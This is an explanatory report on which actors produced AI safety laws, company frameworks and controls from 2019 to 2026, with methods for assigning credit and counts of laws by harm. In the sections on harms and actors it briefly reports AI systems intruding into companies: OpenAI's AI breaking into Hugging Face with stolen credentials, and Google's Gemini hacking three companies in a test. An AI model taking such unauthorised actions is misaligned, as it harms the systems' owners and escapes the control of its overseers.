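# Which Actors Produced AI Safety Measures, 2019 to 2026

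## Safeguards, actors and a short chronology

AI safety measures are the laws, company procedures and technical controls that limit the harm AI systems do. By the end of 2026, three American states had enacted laws on the most capable models, the European Union was applying the first parts of its AI Act, the leading companies had published policies on dangerous capabilities, and government bodies were testing some models before release. Companies, legislators, regulators, researchers, campaigners and large customers can each claim some credit, and many of their claims are compatible because they concern different measures or different parts of the work.

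### What counts as a safeguard

A safeguard is a rule, procedure or technical measure intended to reduce harm by changing how people build, release or use an AI system. A statement of principle alone does not qualify, regardless of how many organisations sign it.

The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work is a clear case because it applies to a specific product and specific users, and carries a fine. Since 2 February 2025, employers in the EU may not use software that infers workers' emotions, with limited exceptions. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

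The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is harder to classify, but it is best treated as a voluntary commitment, meaning a public promise that carries no legal penalty of its own. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official replacement for "artificial intelligence".) Donald Trump signed it with Elon Musk, the chief executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic, and the president of OpenAI. According to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026), the accord calls for companies to keep internal monitoring teams, commission independent outside assessments, and set up independent board committees that receive the audit reports and see that the company fixes what the auditors find. These procedures are fairly specific, but the accord is only "morally binding". Signing it does not change how anyone trains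 or releases a model, so the safeguard begins at each company when its audits start and its committee meets.

Safeguards also differ in the harm they address. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or very large damage. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that state laws in California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The EU's category of "serious incident" has a far lower threshold, the death of one person, and also includes violations of fundamental rights. Present harm is harm already happening to identifiable people, such as discrimination, sexual deepfakes, loss of privacy, or injury to minors from chatbots.

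Some harms from the most capable AI models have already occurred. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, an AI company, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software vulnerability. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, cites intrusions of this sort as evidence that formerly hypothetical risks from these models are now documented.

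### The actors

Developers are the companies that train AI models. The ones that appear most often in this report are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Laws often identify these models by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. The threshold in New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is 10^26 operations. The Act's heavier duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

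National governments can legislate, but in the United States presidents have mostly acted by executive order, which a successor can cancel. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by December 2026. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, told a panel that states stepped in for that reason. Only California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Federal law could override these state laws, which is known as preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement among the attempts so far, none of them a statute. The EU is an actor in its own right because its AI Act applies directly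 to companies that sell into Europe.

Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American one has changed its name twice. In June 2025, the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name most of the literature uses (Investing News Network, *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*). By October 2026, it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*).

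Regulators can impose penalties. The European Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026, and New York's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit that November. Courts mostly act after an injury, by deciding who is liable. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, regards this liability as the United States' default way of governing frontier development.

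The remaining actors have little or no formal power over a developer, though some have a good deal of leverage:

- Nonprofits draft proposals, sue, and keep records of broken promises.
- Academics invent and test techniques, and some help to write the rules. Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's most prominent researchers, chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.
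- Employees see things outsiders do not. In September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over concerns that its own researchers had raised, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.
- The press can force disclosure. The same month Google revealed that its Gemini AI had hacked three companies during a test, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.
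- Platforms, suppliers and buyers can attach conditions to a sale. Nvidia, the chipmaker, now requires some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report.

### Five stages of production

A durable safeguard depends on five jobs. Somebody proposes it, an organisation adopts it, and a legislature, regulator, court or contract makes it binding, so that breaking it has consequences. Somebody checks whether the organisation does what it said, and somebody keeps the safeguard in force once it becomes expensive or unpopular.

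The safety framework is a good example to follow through all five. It is a developer's published policy for testing its models for severe dangers and responding to any it finds. Anthropic's version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally required the company to put a given protection in place or pause if a model reached a given capability. Developers wrote and adopted these policies themselves, and at a 2024 summit in Seoul the major American developers promised governments that they would follow them.

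California then made the framework binding through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which since January 2026 has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied. According to CSIS, the July 2025 text included a duty to retain a third-party evaluator, but the final text did not.

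Outside checking therefore remains rather limited. A third-party audit is an independent organisation's check of a developer's models or procedures, and California's SB 53 requires developers only to disclose whether they used one. Tam's *United States*, a law-firm summary of the new rules, notes that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. SB 53 also did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause in February 2026, a month after the law took effect. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* explains that Anthropic had written a second, thinner document to comply with the law, and that this document did not include the pause.

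Anthropic can claim credit for writing an early and demanding safety framework, and California's legislature for making such frameworks a legal duty. SB 53 deliberately divides the work between companies and government. Ziosi describes it as relying on companies to design their own risk management and empowering government bodies to verify what the companies say about it.

Not every safeguard goes through the stages one at a time. The EU adopted its workplace ban and made it binding in a single act. Other measures stop before the last stage. In November 2026 Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using any newly trained model to research future ones, so the same company proposed and adopted the measure. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* links the procedure to fears of AI systems improving their successors without human intervention.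 Lau and colleagues describe a redraft of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, that would add disclosure and audit duties for this kind of self-improvement, but Congress has not passed the bill.

A rollback is the repeal, weakening, delay or non-enforcement of an adopted safeguard. One law can contain both a rollback and a new safeguard. For example, the EU's Digital Omnibus of July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, and added new prohibitions.

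### Four rival answers

**Developers do the main safety work because they have the knowledge.** Ball, a policy researcher, lists seven tasks for which "only a frontier model developer could take primary responsibility". They include checking training data for security vulnerabilities, researching how to control models, monitoring for illicit requests, and giving models to the government for testing before release. He thinks a central regulator would start behind and stay behind, because agencies adopt new technology late and Congress underfunds them. His example is the bureau that uses outdated computer systems to enforce export controls on AI chips. He also thinks companies would hesitate to give a regulator commercially sensitive information that it might use against them, and that every profession threatened by AI could lobby a single agency to slow AI down.

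Ball wants private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, to certify developers that opt in, so he is not arguing for leaving companies alone. In exchange, those developers would gain protection from lawsuits over what their customers do with the models. His list of tasks shows who has to carry out the work, but not who or what got the developer to do it.

**Only law binds.** Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them. She grants that there was a reasonable case for letting companies lead, since they understood their systems best. Her objection is about incentives: a company that slows down loses ground to competitors that don't, so pressure on any promise grows with the money at stake. Her best witness is Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy and says it created enormous pressure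 to declare that a model lacked the dangerous capabilities. (He does not think Anthropic actually made unreasonable calls.)

Her argument goes further than the slogan, though, because she also finds the existing laws inadequate. They set few requirements for what a framework must contain, provide no independent verification, and do not stop a company from weakening its own framework. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while she puts OpenAI's valuation at $730 billion. She wants independent experts to write the standards under government oversight, as they do in American accounting. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has come to a similar view of voluntary promises. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports his argument that voluntary measures by individual companies are insufficient and that only legislation can secure wide compliance.

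Ball and Gallagher both draw on a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for "regulatory markets", in which government licenses competing private bodies to do the technical work. They differ mostly on whether a developer may decline to take part, as Ball's scheme allows, and on how much damage self-written rules do in the meantime.

**Business and civil society can fill gaps that government leaves.** *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, starts from the premise that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time, because private firms hold the technology and it moves faster than regulation. The study describes three roles for groups outside government. Developers, cloud providers and companies that deploy AI manage technical risk. Purchasers, investors and insurers reward safer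 suppliers through procurement and due diligence. Employers, unions, philanthropies and professional bodies help people through the disruption. The study draws on a literature review, interviews with practitioners and five tabletop exercises, which are a reasonable basis for judging what these groups could do but a weaker one for judging what they have done.

**The actors shaped one another.** Safety frameworks, their publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation appear in every text CSIS compared. CSIS doubts that Europe simply exported its rules. It attributes the similarity to "coevolution", meaning that the texts developed together between 2023 and 2025 among largely the same people. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a compute threshold that most state bills still refer to and that EU negotiators used as a benchmark. Bengio supported a stricter California bill, SB 1047, and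 went on to work on the EU code after the governor vetoed it. The same few companies commented on everything, and some of the nonprofits shared funders. CSIS also observes that the bills that became law were the modest ones, close to what industry already did. The overlap in people shows that ideas could pass from one text to another, but it doesn't show who persuaded whom.

### Chronology, 2019 to 2026

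The first entry below comes from OpenAI's own announcement of its model.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI withholds the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, citing possible misuse | OpenAI's announcement |
| October 2022 | The US restricts exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China | Ball |
| October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI safety | CSIS |
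| May 2024 | Leading AI companies sign the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | CSIS |
| June 2024 | The EU enacts the AI Act | CSIS |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's AI directives | Investing News Network |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53, a year after vetoing SB 1047 | CSIS |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act; Trump orders a task force to challenge state AI laws | CSIS |
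| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its commitment to pause if it cannot meet its safety thresholds | Gallagher |
| July 2026 | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face intrusion; the EU postpones its high-risk duties | KTVU; Legal 500 |
| September 2026 | Trump and technology executives sign the White House Accord | Indian Defense News |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays early training of its next model from November to January | Scripps News |

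New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. That same month, a new House with a Democratic majority takes up federal AI legislation. Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors, has proposed keeping state laws that are more protective than the bill.

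## How credit for a safeguard can be assigned

There are five common ways to work out who deserves credit for a result that several actors produced. They address slightly different questions, and each tends to go wrong in a different way. An invented case makes them easier to compare.

Suppose nonprofit N designs a safeguard, developer D adopts it, and state S makes it binding. Together they reduce harm by 10 units. The table shows what each smaller group would have achieved without the others. All the numbers are invented.

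| Who acts | Harm reduced | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| N | 0 | N publishes a design that nobody uses |
| S | 1 | S passes a vague duty that changes little |
| D | 2 | D adopts a weaker safeguard of its own |
| N and S | 1 | S enacts N's design, but no developer makes it work |
| D and S | 5 | S makes D's weaker safeguard binding |
| N and D | 6 | D adopts N's design but can drop it at any time |
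| N, D and S | 10 | D uses N's design, and the law keeps it in place |

### The counterfactual test

Under the counterfactual test, an actor's credit is the value of the actual result minus the value of what would have happened without that actor. The safeguard is worth 10, and D and S would have achieved 5 without N, so N's credit is 10 − 5 = 5. The same subtraction gives D a credit of 9 and S a credit of 4. The three credits add up to 18, which is more than the safeguard is worth.

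The arithmetic is correct, but N, D and S each include the part of the result that also depended on the others. *The Shapley Value*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives the extreme case of a project worth 1 if everybody takes part and 0 if anyone stays out. Each member's contribution is then the whole project. A sponsor, a committee chair and a governor may all truthfully say that a law would have failed without them, but adding up their claims would count the law three times.

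The credits can also add up to too little. In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz would each have invented without the other, so each gets zero credit. Blame can vanish in the same way. In another of Sempere's examples, ten people each replicate and release the text generator GPT-2, and the first release does all the damage. Each of the ten can say that the damage would have happened without them.

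Even so, the counterfactual is the right figure for some decisions. If D and S have already committed, a donor deciding whether to fund N should consider how much N will add, which is 5. That 5 should not be treated as N's share of the 10.

### Process tracing

The counterfactual test requires a figure for what would have happened otherwise, which nobody observed. Process tracing instead uses records of a single case to find the steps that led from a cause to a result. Bennett's *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation* compares it to detective work. The investigator lists the possible explanations, works out who would have had to tell whom what, and when, under each one, and then looks for evidence of those exchanges.

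Take the claim that N's work led D to adopt the safeguard. The rivals might be that D's own engineers had the idea, that a large customer demanded it, or that D expected S to legislate. Evidence for or against these explanations varies a great deal in strength, and TASO's *Process tracing briefing* credits the political scientist Stephen Van Evera with sorting it into four tests:

- A hoop test is a condition that the claim must meet to stay in contention. D must have known about N's design before deciding. If D approved its own version before N had shown the design to anyone, the claim is dead. If D did know, the claim survives, but so do its rivals.
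- A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very hard to explain if the claim were false, such as a D memo from before the decision recommending N's design because N had found a flaw in D's own. Finding the memo strongly supports the claim. Not finding it does little damage, because companies seldom publish such things.
- A straw in the wind, such as a meeting between N and D, makes the claim slightly more or less likely.
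- A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates all the others. Single pieces of evidence rarely manage this.

Mahoney, who also writes on the method, notes that hoop and smoking-gun tests become straw-in-the-wind tests when there is considerable doubt about them. For instance, an undated memo can't establish what D knew when it decided.

Invented probabilities illustrate the difference in strength. In this example, N's influence and one rival explanation, that D's engineers had the idea themselves, start out equally likely. If a meeting was 80% likely under the first explanation and 60% likely under the second, learning that it took place raises the probability of N's influence from 50% to only 57%. If the memo was 20% likely under the first and 1% likely under the second, finding it raises the probability from 50% to 95%, while searching for it and not finding it lowers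 the probability to 45%. Bennett thinks full calculations of this kind are unsuitable for most case studies, but recommends the reasoning behind them.

The typical error in assigning credit is to tell a persuasive story that leaves out a viable rival explanation. Bennett counts this omission among the most common mistakes, and also warns against tracing a favourite explanation in depth and the others only cursorily. Failing to find a document is good evidence that it doesn't exist only if the search would have found it. TASO borrows the example of feeling in a pocket for change, where finding none is good evidence that there is none. The same reasoning applies to a comment missing from a complete public file on a bill, but not to a company's unpublished email, which a search of public records wouldn't find.

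Contribution analysis is a closely related method with a more modest aim. In John Mayne's version, set out in ILAC's *Contribution Analysis* (2008), an evaluator can infer that a programme contributed to a result when four conditions hold: there was a reasoned account of how the programme would work, it carried out its activities, the expected chain of results followed, and the evaluator has examined other influences and acknowledged any that mattered. Mayne warns that the question of how far a programme caused an outcome may have no meaningful answer when many factors are at work. Itad's *Tools and Tips* (2021) recommends the method for questions about the roles different actors played, and advises against using it to establish attribution. Done well, contribution analysis could support a claim that N played an important part, but not a claim that N deserves 40% of the credit.

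### Comparing texts

If S's law repeats N's wording, part of the chain is already documented. Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, looked for such repetition in the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health care law. They divided 28,891 versions of bills from the same Congress into sections and discarded pairs of sections with little in common. They then compared the remaining pairs using an algorithm designed for genetic sequences, which starts from a run of ten matching words and extends the match in both directions. Each further match raises the score and each mismatch lowers it, and the algorithm stops when there are too many mismatches.

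One match was a requirement that employers give nursing mothers break time, which first appeared in a Senate bill that never left committee. The Affordable Care Act contained many provisions from failed bills, some of them by Republicans. The official record would have been misleading about who wrote the law, because the bill that became it began as a few pages on mortgage assistance for service personnel. LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* says it would clearly be a mistake to credit the health law to that bill's sponsor, Charles Rangel. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) uses shared passages to measure how similar state bills are.

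The usual error is to conclude that one text copied another when both copied a third. If D's policy and S's law contain the same definition, S may have copied D, or both may have copied N. LSE (2015) points out that most studies of how policies spread between American states consider only borrowing from other states, although legislators also take language from interest groups' model bills. Small changes in wording can help identify the source. If D altered two words of N's definition and S's law has the altered version, S probably worked from D's text. Standard clauses on reports or whistleblowers don't help because they appear everywhere, and Wilkerson and colleagues had to filter out such boilerplate.

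A match also doesn't show why the law passed. Route Fifty (2022) cites a press investigation that found 10,000 state bills copied from model legislation over eight years. Only 2,100 of them became law, so supplying the text was not enough to get a bill passed. A text search will also miss ideas that were borrowed without their wording.

### Before and after, with a comparison group

Documents can show where a safeguard came from without showing whether it changed anything. To test for a change, an evaluator can measure a company's conduct before and after an event such as a new law, and take the same measurements at companies the event did not target. The change at those companies is an estimate of how the first company's conduct would have changed without the event. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

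Suppose D's model gives harmful answers to 30% of test questions before S's law and 10% after it, a fall of 20 points. For developers the law doesn't cover, the rate falls from 30% to 18%, or 12 points. The method credits the law with the remaining 8 points. It assumes that D would have improved by 12 points without the law, which is reasonable only if D and the other developers had similar trends before the law.

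The method goes wrong when the comparison companies differ in some way that matters, or when they also react to the event. Bennett notes that people left out of a programme may try harder to catch up, or become demoralised. Developers outside S's jurisdiction might copy D's safeguard, or fear that their own state will legislate next. Part of their 12-point improvement would then be due to the law, and the 8-point estimate would understate the law's effect.

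Comparison companies are also scarce at the frontier. California's SB 53 covers the large developers, so the companies it leaves out are mostly smaller ones with different models. An audit of commercial facial-analysis software did have a comparison group, made up of companies that an earlier audit had not named, but a study of the promises AI companies made at the White House in 2023 had no baseline from before they signed.

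### The Shapley value

None of the methods so far divides the 10 units among N, D and S. The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, does. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, imagines the actors arriving in a random order, with every order equally likely. Each actor's value is the average of what it adds on arrival:

φᵢ = E[v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ)]

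Here v is the worth of a group, Pᵢ is the set of actors who arrived before actor i, and E is the average over all possible orders of arrival. Three actors can arrive in six orders.

| Order of arrival | N adds | D adds | S adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, D, S | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| N, S, D | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| D, N, S | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| D, S, N | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| S, N, D | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| S, D, N | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| **Average** | **2.33** | **5.33** | **2.33** |

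In the third row, for example, D arrives first and achieves 2. N then adds 4, raising the total to 6, and S adds another 4, raising it to 10. Every row sums to 10, so the averages do too, apart from rounding. N and S have equal averages, even though N had the larger counterfactual credit, because S achieves a little by itself, unlike N.

Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies four conditions. Interchangeable actors get equal credit, an actor who would add nothing to any group gets none, the credits add up to the total, and an actor's credit for two separate projects combined is the sum of its credits for each. Newton and Leibniz therefore each get half the credit for calculus. The rule also gives more credit to actors who are harder to replace. In one of Shapley's examples, two people each own a right-hand glove, a third owns a left-hand glove, and a pair sells for $1. The owner of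 the left-hand glove gets about 67 cents and the other two get about 17 cents each. Similarly, N's share would shrink if several nonprofits could have written the design and only one state could have enacted it.

These results depend on the input values. Of the seven in the invented case, only the 10 describes something that happened, and the other six are guesses. Suppose a university would have supplied an equally good design, so that D and S could have achieved 9 without N. N's credit then drops from 2.33 to 1, while D's rises to 6 and S's to 3. Or suppose D would have kept N's design in place for years without any law, so that N and D together were worth 9. S's credit then drops to 1.33. An advocate for any of the three could increase that actor's credit by arguing for a different value in one cell of the table. With ten actors, 1,022 of the 1,023 values would be guesses.

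Someone must also decide who counts as one actor. Sempere imagines a charity whose reminders help an Indian state vaccinate more people. If the government is a single actor, the charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations. If the government is ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share falls to about 45,000, although its work is the same. Shapley adds that giving each group a single number assumes a common scale. Money provides one, but there is no agreed way to weigh fewer sexual deepfakes against a lower chance of catastrophe. The typical error here is false precision, as in the figure 2.33.

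### Four recurring traps

Companies often act before a law requires them to. If D adopts the safeguard a year early because it expects S to legislate, a comparison that begins on the law's first day will show no change. S will get no credit, and D will appear to have acted voluntarily. Bennett suggests starting the comparison when the actors first became aware of what was coming, even through leaks and rumours. Early action may also explain why CSIS found that the frontier bills which became law stayed close to industry practice. Legislators may have written down what companies already did, or companies may have changed their practices because they expected the bills. Even a bill that fails can prompt companies to act early.

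Several causes can also act at once. OpenAI's halted rollout, Google's disclosure of three intrusions and the White House Accord all came in September 2026. If a developer tightened its testing that October, the timing would be consistent with public pressure, the accord or fear of an accident of its own. An investigator would need evidence that fits only one of these causes. Sometimes no such evidence will exist, because the causes worked only in combination.

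Actors also write much of their own history. Companies like to present a safeguard as their own choice, while nonprofits and legislators have donors and voters to satisfy. Bennett observes that programme managers may play down what they inherited from their predecessors, and that decisions about which documents to keep can introduce bias even without a motive. Statements against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Holden Karnofsky helped to design Anthropic's policy, so his remark that it created pressure to declare models safe is more useful than praise from him would have been.

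Credit is hardest to assign for harms that did not happen. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year and a safeguard halves it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe rises from about 90% to 95%, so ten such years would be almost as likely if the safeguard did nothing. Mayne's brief describes how evaluators can avoid this problem for vaccination by counting the vaccinations delivered and relying on earlier programmes for the link to immunity. Safeguards against AI catastrophes have no such record, but evaluators can observe more immediate effects, such as whether a safeguard changed what a company released or held when testers tried to break it.

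## Laws and policies counted by the harm they address

Laws are the easiest evidence of government action to collect, and several organisations sort them by the harm they address. US states have far more laws on deepfakes than on frontier models. Federal documents discuss dangerous AI capabilities about as thoroughly as discrimination, and China's binding rules mostly concern present harm. These counts are a fair guide to what legislators worked on, but they are a poor measure of how much safer people became.

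### State laws in 2025

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2025 and 131 enacted. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the count comes from an analysis by CCIA's chief economist, who estimated that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. A high count helps the case for preemption, but CCIA does not seem to have inflated its figures. MultiState, a commercial legislation tracker, reported higher totals in *2025 State of State AI Policy*, with 1,208 bills introduced and 144 enacted.

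Other trackers use different rules. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts only state laws whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", and finds 150. The Transparency Coalition (2025) followed nearly 600 bills and had found 73 new laws by late October. *The State of State AI*, a report for the Future of Privacy Forum (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), covers only the 210 bills that could affect private companies, about 9% of which became law.

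MultiState's breakdown is the most useful for comparing harms:

| Type of state law enacted in 2025 | Laws | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts deepfakes | 67 | California extends its law on sexual deepfakes |
| Places specific duties on private developers or users of AI | 28 | California's SB 53 |
| Contains no mandate | 27 | Mississippi sets up a task force |
| Places duties only on public bodies | 22 | California police must disclose AI-written reports |

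Of the 144 laws, nearly half address deepfakes, and only two, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, are safety laws for frontier models.

There is no equivalent figure for chatbots or discrimination, but Gluck and colleagues give shares of the bills introduced. Chatbot bills made up 3.8% and frontier bills 2.9%. Bills on high-risk automated decisions, which usually contain the rules against algorithmic discrimination, made up 11.7%, and employment bills another 9.6%. These shares do not reliably indicate what passed. No state enacted a new standalone law on high-risk decisions in 2025, while chatbots were among the most common subjects of the laws states passed. Democrats introduced more than three-quarters of all the bills, but Republicans introduced nearly 41% of those that became law.

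Deepfake laws may pass so easily partly because most of them punish the person who makes or shares the image and require little of the company that built the tool. CCIA's *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for that approach. CCIA also says it worked with New Hampshire's legislative leaders to remove a chatbot bill provision that would have let individuals sue. This is a lobbyist's account of its own success, but it shows that the industry was trying to avoid such lawsuits.

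States have kept passing laws that address present harm. In April 2026, the law firm Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reported that 13 states had enacted or substantially updated AI laws since its previous newsletter. The laws cover subjects from companion chatbots to health insurance.

### Federal documents coded by risk

The largest attempt to sort American policy by risk uses AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The archive held more than 1,000 documents by June 2026, according to ETO's *AI innovation and security executive order, Ghana's National AI Strategy, state docs* (2026). Researchers at MIT used a language model to score each document from 1 to 3 for each of 24 risks. A 1 means the document does not mention the risk, a 2 means it mentions the risk briefly, and a 3 means it describes specific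 measures in some detail, which the researchers call good coverage.

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, applied these scores to 684 federal documents with major activity between January 2020 and January 2026. A document can appear in several rows of this selection:

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
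|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 38 | 10 |

(The paper's appendix prints the descriptions of the fraud and weapons categories under each other's headings, so those two rows may be the wrong way round.)

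By these figures, the US federal government has addressed catastrophic risk. More documents mention dangerous capabilities than discrimination, and almost equal numbers give each good coverage. The possibility of an AI system acting against its makers' intentions gets much less attention, with only ten documents covering it in any detail.

The figures measure attention, though, because the sample includes bills that Congress never passed. The coding is also rough. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* says the team chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 by comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to mark a document as covering a risk when it only contains language about governance. Such errors could easily produce the three-document gap between dangerous capabilities and discrimination.

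AGORA also leaves out most general laws that apply to AI. This matters for finance, which a panel of 272 experts rated extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks. Only 20% of the federal documents on fraud and manipulation mention the financial sector. Hung and colleagues point out that the sector is already heavily regulated, so the low figure may reflect the archive's coverage more than a lack of protection for bank customers.

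### Why a weak law counts as much as a strong one

A count adds one for every law, whatever the law does. Mississippi's task force and California's SB 53 each add one to MultiState's total. In Hung and colleagues' sample, a section of a flood-monitoring law that mentions AI as a possible research priority for a fellowship programme counts as much as a major executive order. Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act began as a sweeping bill and lost most of its duties for private companies before it passed, but it would have added one to the total in either form.

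Some of the laws and policies counted remove or limit regulation. Stanford HAI's count of 58 federal AI regulations in 2025 includes President Trump's order replacing Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, so a rollback raises the total. Stanford HAI also lists Montana's Right to Compute Act among the prominent state laws of that year. The act limits the government's power to restrict the use of computing, though it also requires risk management policies for critical infrastructure that AI controls.

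Comparisons between countries are even less reliable, because governments use different legal instruments. Stanford HAI counts 25 national AI laws in the United States, 17 in South Korea and one in China from 2016 to 2025. China's main AI rules are measures issued by a government agency, which would explain the country's low count. Stanford HAI cautions that one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones.

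Counting sections instead of whole laws prevents a long statute from counting the same as a one-page bill. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) does this, and assigns a risk to a section only where a specific passage supports it. Somebody still has to judge how strict each section is. An online essay, *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, attempts that judgement by scoring 21 laws, policies and company frameworks against 29 risks, from 0 if the document ignored the risk to 3 if it had both provisions and a way to enforce them. The average was 0.64. One person assigned the scores, and a low average is partly inevitable because nobody would expect a deepfake law to deal with bioweapons. Still, a scale that requires enforcement for its top score is a better measure than a count of documents.

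### What the main present-harm laws require

The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-generated ones. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person shown is a minor. Online platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Congress gave platforms a year to set up the process, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal requirement. Victims don't need to find out who made the image or which model generated it, so the requirement is useful even when prosecution is hopeless.

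California's SB 243 deals with companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Since January 2026, operators have had to disclose that the chatbot is an AI where a reasonable person might be misled, and to maintain a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. For users they know to be minors, they must also issue break reminders at least every three hours and take measures against sexually explicit material. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Operators' annual reports to the state begin in July 2027, which CCIA, an opponent of the bill, gives as the date for the law itself.

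New York's companion law took effect slightly earlier, in November 2025. It also requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service, and a reminder at least every three hours that the user is not talking to a human. The reminder is required for adults as well as children. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. New York added another law on minors in October 2026.

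Both companion laws leave many decisions to the operator. California requires a suicide protocol to use evidence-based methods of measuring suicidal thoughts. The operator still designs the protocol and decides how sensitive its detection should be, so an operator could comply and still miss many users in danger.

The EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices is stricter, because no amount of documentation makes a banned use lawful. Besides emotion recognition at work and in schools, Article 5 prohibits:

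- manipulative techniques, or the exploitation of a person's age, disability or poverty, where they cause significant harm;
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality;
- building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV;
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation;
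- live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people.

All of these prohibitions took effect at the same time as the workplace ban. Most have conditions that determine how much they achieve. The ban on manipulation, for instance, covers only techniques that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to, so it does not apply to software that is merely persuasive.

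### China's rules

Since August 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China has required providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). A provider must show that its model avoids discrimination, respects individual rights, is adequately transparent and reliable, and upholds "core socialist values". The last condition is political control of speech, and being part of the same assessment does not make it a safeguard. A recommended national standard from April 2025 gives testing criteria for 31 categories of risk.

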